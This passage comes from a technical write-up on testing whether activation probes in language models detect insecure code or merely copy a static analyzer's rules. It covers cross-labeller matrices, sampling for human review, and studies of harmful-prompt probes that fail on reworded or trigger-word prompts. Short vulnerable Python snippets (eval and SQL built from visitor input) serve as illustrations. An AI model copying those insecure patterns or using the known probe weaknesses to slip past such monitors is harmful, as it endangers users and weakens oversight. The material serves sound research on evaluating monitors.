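    formulas = {'week': '7 * 24', 'year': '365 * 24'}
    expr = formulas.get(request.args.get('expr', ''), '0')
    return str(eval(expr))

# Edit 2: keeps the flaw, but without the listed call
def total(request):
    expr = request.args.get('expr', '')
    return subprocess.check_output(['python3', '-c', f'print({expr})'])

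# Edit 3: changes only the names
def f1(a):
    b = a.args.get('expr', '')
    return str(eval(b))
```

The rule flags the first and third edits but not the second. An attacker can exploit the second and third but not the first. The hypotheses predict these changes in the probe's score:

| Edit | Probe reads the rule pattern | Probe reads insecurity | Probe reads names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call kept, use made harmless | Stays high | Falls | Little change |
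| 2. Flaw kept, call removed | Falls | Stays high | Little change |
| 3. Names changed | No change | No change | Changes |

If a probe depends partly on both, its score would fall partway after each of the first two edits. Researchers should compare the falls using w·h + b, the total before the sigmoid, because a substantial fall in this total, from 6 to 4, lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. If removing the call lowers the total by 4 on average and making it harmless lowers it by 1, the probe's score on these programs depends mainly on the call.

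Results from one program are weak evidence, because every edit has side effects. The second edit, for example, introduces `subprocess`, which may raise the probe's score by itself. A researcher would need to test many programs, make each change in several ways, and rerun the analyzer and the exploit on every version. A high score after the first edit would be a false alarm, but its cause would be unclear, because the language model itself may have failed to represent that the visitor's choice is now harmless.

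The researcher also needs neutral edits of about the same size, because irrelevant changes can affect a detector's output. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six retrained language models on code altered by 11 kinds of edit that leave a function's security unchanged. These models were again detectors, not probes. On average, the edits lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on one dataset and F1 by 4.3 points on another.

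Accuracy losses differed widely between edits, which the averages don't show. Renaming the function or its parameters lowered accuracy by about one point or less. Adding a call to a new function that does nothing lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector, and reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6. Renaming is therefore an easy test for a vulnerability probe, and the rule-pattern and insecurity hypotheses predict the same result on it.

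In another of the edits, similar to the first edit to `total`, Risse and Böhme pasted code from the training set into each function as a comment. Such a comment can add the text of a dangerous call without making the function less safe. Accuracy fell by 2.1 to 11.5 points. Risse and Böhme did not separate comments that contained dangerous calls from the rest, so the fall may have other causes.

Risse and Böhme also tested the detectors on vulnerable functions and their patched versions. Average accuracy was 65.7% on the standard test but 43.4% on these pairs. A detector that labels both versions the same gets one of the two right, so a score below 50% means that when the detectors labelled the two versions differently, they were more often wrong than right.

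### The same tests on harmful prompts

The most detailed tests of whether probes rely on surface features come from two studies of harmful requests to chatbots, neither of which covers code. They show that a probe with nearly perfect accuracy can rely on surface features, but they don't measure how often vulnerability probes do.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token of a prompt to distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones. Across models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Simple n-gram classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. On two collections of malicious prompts outside the training data, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts.

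Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The equivalent in code is to keep a listed call but make its use harmless. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased those versions to change their form too, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", the typical phrasing and structure of malicious prompts.

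Wang and colleagues also found that the probes relied on trigger words. The probes wrongly flagged harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", 40% to 80% of the time. When the researchers asked the probed models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The models could evidently recognise harm, but the probes could fit their training data without using that ability.

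The cleaned prompts are stronger evidence than the n-gram comparison because they test what the probes respond to, not just what could have predicted the labels. The paraphrasing result is weaker because it lacks a comparison with harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way, so it doesn't rule out that GPT-4o's rewording makes these probes classify any prompt as harmless.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, such as a request to spread malware and a request to analyse it in an authorised investigation. In each of five models, the probe was the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test set, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs of requests.

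The loss was worse in practice than those figures show. With cut-offs chosen on the broad data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The harmful request in a pair scored higher 83% to 93% of the time, but a dangerous topic raised both scores. A vulnerability probe could fail in the same way if it gave all password-handling code a high score and the insecure versions a slightly higher one.

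Schwarz's text-only baselines counted short runs of words or characters (n-grams), giving more weight to the rarer ones. On the broad data, they reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987, only slightly below the probes. On the matched pairs, they fell to between 0.535 and 0.567, while the probes scored much higher. The probes were therefore using information that the n-gram counts missed, but this made little difference to the scores on the broad data. A tie with an n-gram baseline on ordinary data, like the one Wang and colleagues found, does not rule out such a difference.

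The two studies' results on trigger words conflict. Schwarz's probes blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the collection on which Wang and colleagues saw false alarm rates of 40% to 80%. The probes differed in how they pooled tokens, fitted their weights and set their cut-offs, and any of these differences could have contributed to the conflict. Schwarz was also the only author of his study and reviewed the model-written pairs alone, and only three of the five models met all the criteria set in advance for the failure.

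### Training on safe uses of the same call

If a probe relies on a call such as `eval`, researchers can train it on code in which the call doesn't predict the label. Adding safe uses of `eval` isn't enough if all the code without `eval` is labelled secure, because code with the call is still more likely to be labelled insecure. The training set must contain equal numbers of four versions of each program: insecure with the call, secure with the call, insecure without it and secure without it. The call is then equally common in secure and insecure code, so the probe can't use it alone to predict the label and has to find some other difference.

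The new labels have to come from how the researcher built the programs, or from people who checked them, because the analyzer would flag every safe use of `eval`.

Experiments suggest that this training can teach detectors to handle only the kind of edit they were trained on. When Risse and Böhme applied the same kind of edit to the training and test code, the detectors regained 69% of the lost accuracy on one dataset and 66% of the lost F1 on the other. When the kinds of edit differed, the detectors did slightly worse on average than without the extra training. Similarly, a probe trained on code with edits like the first one above might learn that a dictionary before `eval` means the code is safe. A researcher could detect this by making the call harmless in one way in the training code and in another way in the test code.

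Schwarz's probes did work well when trained on matched pairs. On three of the models, they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. But a classifier on word counts, trained in the same way, reached 0.955 on the main collection, and adding the activations to text-based features brought no measurable improvement. The pairs shared a topic but still differed in words that predicted the label. Code pairs can have the same defect, so the n-gram baseline needs to be run again on the new training set.

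## Does the probe agree with a labeller it was not trained on?

A probe that beats every surface baseline may still have learned a labelling rule, if the rule is too complicated for the baselines to express. Cross-labeller transfer checks for this by comparing the probe's scores with the verdicts of a labeller that had no part in its training:

1. Give the same snippets to several labellers, such as CodeQL, an AI judge and a set of security tests, and record every verdict.
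2. Split the snippets into training code and held-out code, keeping all programs for one task on the same side.
3. Train one probe on each labeller's verdicts, using the same activations every time.
4. Compute every probe's AUROC against every labeller's verdicts on the held-out code.

Entry (i, j) of the results matrix is the AUROC of the probe trained on labeller i's labels and measured against labeller j's. The diagonal contains the ordinary held-out scores. Yan and Yao report only diagonal results because all their labels came from CodeQL.

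A high diagonal entry, where the same tool labels the training and test code, is weak evidence that a probe has learned insecurity. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model analyse 200 pieces of code. They used fixed text rules to label whether each analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed exploitability, but the rules did not check whether the analysis was correct. Probes predicted these labels with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.98, and classifiers that had only the text did about as well.

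An entry off the diagonal can also be high even if the probe only copies the labeller it was trained on. In the invented dataset of 1,000 snippets, let the truth be the second labeller. A probe that reads only the call has an AUROC of 0.76 against the truth, because the call and insecurity often occur together. A probe that perfectly copies labeller i's flags has an AUROC of (1 + t − f)/2 against labeller j, where t is the share of snippets flagged by j that i also flags (200/300 in the example) and f is the share of snippets passed by j that i flags (100/700). An entry has to beat this baseline to show that the probe does more than copy labeller i.

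The diagonal entry for labeller j also matters, because it shows how well a probe can predict j's verdicts when it trains on them directly. Suppose that, on security tests, copying CodeQL's flags would score 0.52, a probe trained on CodeQL's labels scores 0.58, and a probe trained on the test results scores 0.70. The CodeQL probe's score is then a third of the way from 0.52 to 0.70. If the probe trained on the test results also scored only 0.58, the CodeQL probe would be doing as well as anyone could expect.

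### Splitting the code by the first labeller's verdict

A stricter version of the test computes the probe's AUROC against labeller j separately for the snippets that labeller i flagged and those it did not. Labeller i's label is constant within each group, so a probe that copies it scores 0.5 in both.

The table applies this to three probes for the invented dataset. The mixed probe is the probe from the earlier training example after its first step, when its weight on the call is about twice its weight on insecurity.

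| AUROC measured against | Probe for the call | Probe for insecurity | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyzer, all 1,000 snippets | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| The truth, all 1,000 snippets | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The truth, 700 unflagged snippets | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The truth, 300 flagged snippets | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The truth, 200 snippets that the analyzer got wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

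Among the 700 unflagged snippets, the probe for the call gives every snippet the same score, while the probe for insecurity ranks the 100 insecure ones first. The mixed probe also ranks them first, because within this group the call no longer affects the order. The split therefore detects any information about insecurity in the scores, even if it has little weight. (In real activations, noise would drown a very small weight.)

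In the last row, the mixed probe gets every pair wrong because it scores every safe snippet that contains the call above every insecure snippet that lacks it. The call therefore has more weight in the probe's score than insecurity does. Any cut-off low enough to catch the 100 insecure snippets without the call would also flag the 100 safe snippets with it. A researcher needs both measurements, since a probe can contain information about insecurity and still follow the analyzer when the analyzer is wrong.

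Small groups make the split unreliable. If m snippets are insecure and n are secure, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). With 100 insecure and 600 secure snippets, the standard error is 0.03, so an uninformative probe could easily score 0.54 by chance.

Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 Python programs already have labels from CodeQL, Semgrep and human reviewers, which is enough for a small matrix. CodeQL passed about 866 of the programs, of which roughly 280 were vulnerable. The standard error in that group would be about 0.02, or somewhat larger in practice because programs for the same task resemble each other.

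Splitting the programs by verdict doesn't remove the influence of the task. Rahman and colleagues found that the CWE alone predicts, with an AUROC of 0.77, whether a working program fails its security test. The task explains 57% of the variance in insecurity, and the model that wrote the code explains 6%. If password-handling code fails its tests unusually often, a probe could therefore do well among unflagged programs by giving all such code a high score.

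Comparing only programs written for the same task avoids this problem. Rahman and colleagues tested methods for choosing among six programs that the same model wrote for one task, using cases where some of the working programs were secure and others were not. Choosing the program with the fewest relevant analyzer findings gave a secure one 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice. Choosing the program for which a 32-billion-parameter model was least likely to answer "yes, vulnerable" gave a secure one 74.2% of the time. A probe that had copied the analyzers would do barely better than random here, so a higher score would be hard to explain by the analyzers' rules.

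This comparison excludes most insecure programs. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 86% of insecure working programs had only insecure siblings (other samples from the same model, task and sampling temperature). Pooling programs from several models would give more usable comparisons.

### Another analyzer, an AI judge or a security test?

The choice of second labeller largely determines what the test can show. The table gives the copying baseline for several combinations, calculated from the flag rates and overlaps in data from Firouzi and Ghafari, Rahman and colleagues, and Lunghi and colleagues. The overlap between CodeQL and Semgrep is approximate.

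| Flags that the probe copies | Labels used to test it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | CodeQL, on GPT-4o's Python | 0.73 |
| CodeQL | Semgrep, on the same programs | 0.65 |
| CodeQL | Human reviewers, on the same programs | 0.62 |
| Semgrep | Human reviewers, on the same programs | 0.61 |
| Four analyzers | Security tests for 899 tasks | 0.52 |
| Semgrep and Bandit | SecEvalPlus security tests | 0.51 |
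| Semgrep and Bandit | Live exploits on BaxBench | 0.48 |

A probe that had learned only Semgrep's rules would look moderately successful on test labels from CodeQL, but no better than guessing on labels from exploits.

Transfer between two analyzers is most misleading when they share rules. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' experiments, a program ran Semgrep on each new line that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote and made the model rewrite any line that raised an alert. On RiskyPy, Semgrep's flag rate fell from 90.0% to 31.1%. Bandit's flag rate also fell, although Bandit had played no part. Lunghi and colleagues consider this second fall weak evidence of any wider benefit, because the two tools share rules. The same caution applies to a probe trained on Semgrep's labels and tested on Bandit's. Splitting the programs by one analyzer's verdict helps avoid reporting a false success. In the SecDrift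 data, Semgrep found nothing that Bandit had missed, so the programs that Bandit passed contain no Semgrep flags and an AUROC cannot be computed for them.

An AI judge may also have learned the analyzers' rules, since their documentation is public and programmers discuss them widely. It could then flag `verify=False` for the same reason CodeQL does. Lunghi and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.1, evidently did more than apply those rules, because it rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs on RiskyPy as secure. Researchers still need to check a judge's independence each time by measuring how well the analyzer's flags predict its verdicts.

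A judge can also be independent of the analyzer but unreliable. Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the code and a reference answer and had them grade written security analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their majority vote matched the human grade for 42% of one model's analyses, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Their agreement with people had a kappa of 0.16 to 0.29, compared with 0.56 between two people. Grading an analysis differs from judging code, but if a labeller were this noisy, a low entry in the matrix would be poor evidence against a probe.

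The probe may score low if the second labeller checks for flaws that the first has no rule for, because its training data had no positive examples of them. It may also score high by recognising web applications, if both labellers flag mostly those. Researchers can reduce both effects by computing each entry separately for every CWE that both labellers cover.

A new set of labels often comes with new code, so a change in the probe's score is hard to interpret. A probe trained on CodeQL's labels for short Python scripts might do badly on human labels for C++ functions just because the language is different. Testing it on CodeQL's labels for the same C++ functions would show how much of the drop remains when the labeller stays the same. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests probes that predict which of five hidden concepts a language model was fine-tuned on, and reports a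 matrix of their scores under other fine-tuning and prompting set-ups. High scores in the matrix show that a probe isn't tied to one set-up, but they couldn't reveal a fault in the labels, because all the labels come from the same source.

### What security tests can and cannot label

Security tests are the best second labeller for large amounts of model-written code, because they can check a program's behaviour without referring to its text. One of Rahman and colleagues' tests hashes the same password twice and requires two different results. It accepts any correct way of adding a salt and rejects any program without one, whichever functions the program calls.

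However, a low score against test labels is ambiguous. Analyzer flags contain so little information about these tests that a probe trained on them might miss a representation of insecurity even if the language model has one. This would show that the flags are poor training data, but not that the activations lack the information.

Another difficulty is that a probe could score well by recognising code that doesn't run, if researchers labelled every unexploited application "secure". An exploit can't succeed against a server that never starts, and *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, notes that many applications written for BaxBench fail before anyone can meaningfully test their security. When Lunghi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-flash repair its BaxBench applications using Bandit's reports, the share that an exploit broke fell from 32.1% to zero, but the share that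 worked fell from 65.9% to 2.4%.

The remedy is to keep only programs that pass their functional tests, which can leave very few. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B produced 12 working applications on Lunghi and colleagues' 84 BaxBench tasks. Existing benchmarks also cover a limited range of flaws. According to *SoK*, CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs, while BaxBench's 392 tasks cover 13 CWEs and are built from only 28 application scenarios.

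### Models trained to answer like a flawed labeller

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether vulnerability probes agree with a second labeller on the same code. The experiment with the closest logic used general questions instead of code. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base language models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob".

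Several of Bob's mistakes follow rules much like an analyzer's. He decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another by checking whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never", and whether a review is positive by checking whether it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

One comparison isolates the effect of the training labels. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the models' final-layer activations from Bob's prompts, using Bob's answers as labels. On hard questions, these probes predicted the truth with an average AUROC of 0.53. Probes trained on correct answers, using activations from the same kind of prompt, reached about 0.86. The truth could therefore be predicted from the activations, but not by probes trained on a flawed labeller's answers. In the two tasks where Bob follows a word list, the probes trained on his answers scored higher, at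 0.65 and 0.69, presumably because his rules are often right.

This supports the rule-pattern hypothesis, but these models had been fine-tuned to produce Bob's answers, which made their final layer more likely to represent those answers. The models in vulnerability research were not trained to produce CodeQL's verdicts. This difference probably matters little for a rule about a single argument, because that argument is easy to read anyway, but it could matter for taint tracking.

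In the same study's better-known and more encouraging result, probes trained on Alice's prompts and correct answers mostly continued to predict the truth on Bob's prompts, where the model's output was wrong. Mallen and colleagues tested this only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, like the last row of the table for the invented dataset. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe's predictions match the truth, and 0 means that they match Bob's answers. Predictions from probes on middle layers tended to match the truth, while those from later layers sometimes matched the model's output. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's knowledge and Alice's when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) found similar transfer in Mamba, a model with a different architecture.

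Mallen and colleagues suggest applying this to code. They would train a vulnerability classifier where people are confident of the answer, then use it where a model has learned to write insecure code. Their proposal depends on correct training labels. A probe trained on CodeQL's output is like the probes trained on Bob's answers, at least where CodeQL is wrong.

### From patched functions to new types of flaw

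Wiryadi's study is the best available test of whether a vulnerability probe works beyond the flaws it was trained on. Wiryadi trained probes for five open models on Python pairs from SVEN, a collection of functions before and after a security fix. The pairs covered four CWEs: path traversal, operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. On 152 held-out functions from other projects, the probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85.

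The main test used PatchEval, a benchmark of disclosed vulnerabilities in real software. Wiryadi selected 234 Python cases whose labels included none of the four training CWEs. In 147 of them, the developers had fixed the flaw by changing a single function. The probe scored the vulnerable version higher than its fix in 61% to 67% of these 147 cases, depending on the model, against 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence intervals all exclude 50%, but some only just, and the lowest starts at 52.7%. In preliminary runs, the probe did no better than chance on vulnerability types common in C and C++.

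A pattern specific to SQL injection can't explain success on other types of flaw. For three of the models, the type of flaw made almost no difference. Across all fixes, regardless of how many functions they changed, DeepSeek-Coder, Devstral and Llama scored 65% to 67% on the trained types and 62% to 67% on the others. The two Qwen models dropped about ten points, from 76% and 80% to 66% and 69%, so part of what their probes had learned was probably specific to the training types.

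Vulnerable functions differ from their fixes in some general way, which may not be insecurity. Rahman and colleagues observe that secure programs are typically longer because a security fix often adds a check or an error message. Wiryadi's probes all used a form of max pooling, which takes the highest value across tokens. A longer function has more tokens that could produce a high value, so the score could depend partly on length. Wiryadi reports no baseline for length or the number of checks, though counting `if` statements in the 147 pairs would be a quick way to get one.

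The study also uses the same kind of labeller for training and testing. The labels in both datasets come from developers' patches, so the probes transferred to new code and new flaws but never had an analyzer's rules to copy. With a small extension, a researcher could test agreement across labellers: run CodeQL on the SVEN projects, train a second probe on its labels for the same functions, and test both probes on the PatchEval cases where CodeQL labels the vulnerable version and the fix the same way. A probe that copied CodeQL would score 50% on those cases.

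### Probes trained on test results

Sternfeld and colleagues used CWEval's tests instead of the analyzer to label code, but they too trained and tested on labels from the same source. They made small random changes to each prompt, such as replacing one letter, and had three coding models write a program for every variant. They made 18 changes at each token, which gave about 2,000 variants of a typical prompt. Some changes affected security. For example, when "otherwise," became "otherwiseV" in a request to unpack an archive, DeepSeek-Coder left out the check that keeps files inside the destination folder.

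Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe on the prompt's last token for each combination of model, programming language and flaw where at least 10% of the changes to the prompt altered the outcome. Each probe mostly compared variants of one prompt, so it couldn't score well by recognising the topic. But it could learn which words in that prompt are risky to misspell, because the held-out variants included changes at the same positions as the training variants.

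The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each model. Flaws in handling input were easier to predict than those that depend on one local choice. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest this is because a model commits early to adding a validation step, which changes the shape of the whole function, but chooses an algorithm or a setting only when it reaches that point in the code.

Their own comparison with functional tests weakens the connection to security. The main target was whether a program is both functional and secure, and they also trained probes to predict whether it is functional at all:

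| Flaw that the task tests for | Functional and secure | Functional |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.830 | 0.713 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| Weak AES encryption | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Predictable salt | 0.698 | 0.710 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | 0.665 |
| Weak DSA keys | 0.584 | 0.611 |

The two columns are nearly the same except for command injection. The functional probes also did better on input handling (0.731) than on local choices (0.675), so the contrast between the two groups of flaws isn't specific to security. It may exist only because damage is easier to detect in some tasks' prompts.

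Broken programs can make up most of the failures when a label combines functionality and security. With the original prompts, 15% of CodeLlama's C programs were functional and 10% were both functional and secure, so 94% of the programs that failed the combined test were broken. In Python, 40% of the programs that failed were broken. For C, a probe could get most of its score by predicting failure of any kind.

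Scoring the probe only on programs that pass the functional test would separate security from functionality. The combined label for these programs depends only on the security test, so a probe that predicts only functionality would score about 0.5. Sternfeld and colleagues don't report this result, or how well the functional probes predict the combined label. They would have fewer examples for this comparison, because changes that affect security but leave the program functional are less common, and few flaws had 50 or more of them.

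## Who is right when the probe and its labeller disagree?

Security tests and AI judges also make mistakes, so scoring a probe against a second labeller can't show whether the probe has learned insecurity. Researchers can get stronger evidence by having people check whether a sample of the code is actually insecure. To choose the sample, they can sort the code into four groups: flagged by both the probe and the labeller, by only the probe, by only the labeller, or by neither.

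The table describes an invented set of 10,000 held-out snippets, of which 1,978 are insecure. It gives the size of each cell and the share of its snippets that are insecure. The last two columns give the shares reviewers would find in cells of the same size if the probe detected insecurity perfectly, or if it copied the labeller apart from random errors.

| Cell | Snippets | Insecure in the example | Perfect detector | Copy with random slips |
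|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,800 | 75% | 100% | 64% |
| Probe only | 400 | 40% | 100% | 6% |
| Labeller only | 600 | 30% | 0% | 64% |
| Neither | 7,200 | 4% | 0% | 6% |

Even a probe that has learned only the labeller's rule will sometimes disagree with the labeller, because real probes don't fit their labels exactly. If it disagrees at random, the 600 snippets that only the labeller flagged are a random sample of all 2,400 it flagged, 64% of which are insecure. The 400 that only the probe flagged are a random sample of the 7,600 that the labeller passed, 6% of which are insecure. The labeller would then be right in about 760 of the 1,000 disagreements.

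In the example, the probe is right in 580 of the 1,000 disagreements. Of the 400 snippets that only the probe flags, 160 are insecure, and of the 600 that only the labeller flags, 420 are secure. The probe's departures from its labels therefore contain information about which code is insecure, although that information could come from a correlate such as code length.

The disagreements reveal nothing about mistakes that the probe and the labeller share. Melo, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling*, give a pair of database queries much like these:

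```python
# insecure: the visitor's text becomes part of the SQL command
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name='{name}'")

# secure: the database receives the text separately, as a value
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name=?", (name,))
```

A coarse rule that flags any `execute` call near a visitor's text flags both queries. If a probe has learned that rule, the secure query falls in the "both flag" cell, and reviewers will miss the mistake unless they also check code on which the two verdicts agree.

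### Choosing and reviewing the snippets

Reviewers should check a random sample of, say, 100 snippets from every cell, because a random sample of 400 from the whole set would contain only about 16 of the snippets that the probe alone flags. The results then need weights, because each reviewed snippet represents four snippets in the "probe only" cell but 72 in the "neither" cell. The estimated number of insecure snippets is each cell's size times the share of its sample that reviewers found insecure, summed over the four cells.

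Leaving out the weights can reverse a comparison. In the example, reviewers would find 75 + 40 + 30 + 4 = 149 insecure snippets among the 400. The probe flagged 115 of these (77%) and the labeller flagged 105 (70%), so the probe appears to have better recall, but with the weights the labeller's recall is slightly better.

Before the review starts, the researchers should write down a threat model that states who the attacker is, which inputs the attacker controls, where the code runs and what counts as harm. Without one, reviewers can reach and defend opposite verdicts on the earlier script that uses `verify=False` with a local test server. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had an AI agent test vulnerability labels in public datasets by attacking the code. On one dataset, the agent's verdicts differed from those of an earlier human review for 21 of 92 functions. Much of this disagreement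 arose because the agent and the human reviewers were answering different questions. In 17 of the 21 cases, the agent had demonstrated some defect in the function, while the reviewers had decided that the reported vulnerability was in another function or that the patch wasn't a security fix.

Reviewers should not see either verdict, since knowing that CodeQL flagged a line can make them look for reasons to agree. Formatting can also give a verdict away. *ABSENTIA* (2026) notes that an analyzer reports a line number, a rule and a short message, while an AI agent may add a written rationale. The AI judge in that study is not told which tool produced a finding, but it would be safer for a probe study to give reviewers only the code and its context. AI reviewers need the same precaution. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies how AI auditors defer to an analyzer's notes, one prompt tells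 the auditors to treat every note "as an unverified claim, not as a fact".

Two people should judge each snippet separately and then discuss any disagreements. Zhang and Chen did this for 581 of the agent's decisions, sampled at random within each dataset and type of decision. They withheld the agent's decision until the two reviewers had agreed. The reviewers supported 545 decisions, contradicted 12 and found too little evidence for 24. The blinding was probably imperfect, because the reviewers worked from the inputs and logs of the agent's own attacks, which would often have let them guess its decision.

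Some snippets will remain undecided, and dropping them probably makes every detector look better, because they tend to be the hard ones. In *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025), two people labelled each analyzer warning and a third settled conflicts, but the researchers removed any warning still in dispute. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) also discards warnings from the company Tencent that its reviewers left unresolved. Researchers can instead calculate each result twice, counting the undecided snippets first as secure and then as insecure. If 10 of the 96 "neither" snippets that counted as secure in the example were really undecided, the probe's recall could be anywhere from 56% to 76%.

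Where possible, reviewers should support a verdict of "insecure" with a working exploit. Zhang and Chen describe a patch to the compression library zstd that changed four functions, all of which the BigVul dataset labels vulnerable. An agent found an input that made one of them write a byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer. The same input produced an ordinary error in the patched version. The patch only added debugging messages to the other three functions.

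Exploits need checking too. In the agent's first attempt on zstd, its own test code caused the overflow and no library code ran. A failed attack is weak evidence that code is secure, since the attacker may have tried the wrong input. Zhang and Chen's agent could reject a "vulnerable" label only if the attack had reached the disputed line, the tools could have detected the fault, and the source code showed why the attack failed. It left 22% of the functions undecided.

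### What 400 reviews can establish

Multiplying each cell's size by its insecure share gives 1,350 insecure snippets that both the probe and the labeller flagged, 160 that only the probe flagged, 180 that only the labeller flagged and 288 that neither flagged. The probe flagged 2,200 snippets, of which 1,510 are insecure, so its precision is 68.6%. The labeller flagged 2,400, of which 1,530 are insecure, so its precision is 63.8%. There are 1,978 insecure snippets in all, so the probe's recall is 76.3% and the labeller's is 77.4%.

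Reviewers would have to estimate these figures from the sample. If they checked 100 snippets per cell and happened to find exactly the true shares, they would get the 95% confidence intervals in the table. These are calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when a share is close to zero.

| Cell | Insecure, of 100 checked | Interval for the share | Insecure snippets in the whole cell |
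|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 75 | 66% to 82% | 1,183 to 1,484 |
| Probe only | 40 | 31% to 50% | 124 to 199 |
| Labeller only | 30 | 22% to 40% | 131 to 238 |
| Neither | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 113 to 708 |

Most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the "neither" cell because it is so large, even though it has the lowest share of insecure code and the narrowest interval in percentage points. Varying only this cell's count across its interval changes the probe's recall from 84% at the low end to 63% at the high end. Doing the same for the "both flag" cell moves recall only between 74% and 78%. One more insecure snippet among the 100 checked in the "neither" cell would add 72 missed flaws to the estimate and lower recall from 76.3% to 73.7%.

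With all four cells combined, the probe's recall is 76%, give or take 11 points, and the "neither" cell contributes about 94% of the variance in that estimate. Precision doesn't depend on that cell, and its margin of error is about 7 points.

The comparison between the probe and the labeller is much more certain than either one's recall, because both miss every flaw in the "neither" cell and an error in that count moves their recalls up or down together. The labeller's recall is 1.0 point higher, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, and the probe's precision is 4.9 points higher, with a margin of 2.9. The probe is right in 580 of the 1,000 disagreements, with a margin of 66. These reviews would therefore show that the probe is somewhat more precise than the labeller, but not which has the better recall or how many flaws both miss.

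A researcher who cares mainly about recall could assign about 280 of the 400 checks to the "neither" cell, which would cut the margin from 11 points to about 7.5. The best division for this purpose leaves only a dozen checks for the "probe only" cell, too few to compare the probe with the labeller. It may be better to split the "neither" cell again by an AI judge's verdicts. If the judge flags 500 of the 7,200 snippets and most of the missed flaws are among them, a modest number of checks there would remove much of the uncertainty. Reviewers would still have to sample the other 6,700, in case the judge misses the same flaws as the probe and the labeller.

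### What happens if reviewers check only the disagreements

Checking only the 1,000 snippets on which the probe and the labeller disagree takes less work than checking them all, and it still shows which is more accurate, because snippets on which they agree don't affect the difference. The probe is right on 580 of the disputed snippets and the labeller on 420, so the probe's overall accuracy is 1.6 points higher.

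If researchers treat the agreed verdicts as correct, the probe would appear to have a precision of 89% instead of 69%, a recall of 92% instead of 76%, and an accuracy of 95.8% instead of 88.4%. The labeller's figures would rise as well. The most serious error for the question of copying is that the probe would appear to repeat none of the labeller's mistakes, because every repeated mistake is in a cell that nobody checked. This would be true of any probe, even a perfect copy of the labeller.

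*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of security scanners for AI agents' add-ons, recommends studying disagreement between two detectors because a shared mechanism can inflate their agreement but not their disagreement. That is a good reason to distrust agreement as confirmation, and equally to check some of the agreed cases by hand, since errors caused by a shared mechanism would be among them.

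Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new test for respiratory infections and an established one disagreed on 86 results. A third test agreed with the new one on 55 of them. The researchers did not change any results on this basis, because they had used the third test only on disagreements and it had its own limitations. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* finds that, in screening trials where patients take two tests, the bias in the results depends partly on the chance that both tests miss the same case.

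### Shared mistakes may be copied or just hard to avoid

The labeller makes 1,318 mistakes in the example. It wrongly flags 450 snippets that the probe also flags and 420 that the probe passes. It also misses 288 insecure snippets that the probe misses too and 160 that the probe catches. The probe therefore repeats 450 + 288 = 738 of the mistakes, a repeated-error rate of 56%.

This is far more than chance would produce. The probe is wrong about only 11.6% of all snippets, and 4.8% of those that the labeller gets right. Both detectors make errors at different rates on secure and insecure code, so a fairer benchmark assumes that their errors are independent within each class. The probe would then repeat about 14% of the labeller's mistakes. It would repeat about 82% if it were a copy of the labeller with random errors, as in the first table.

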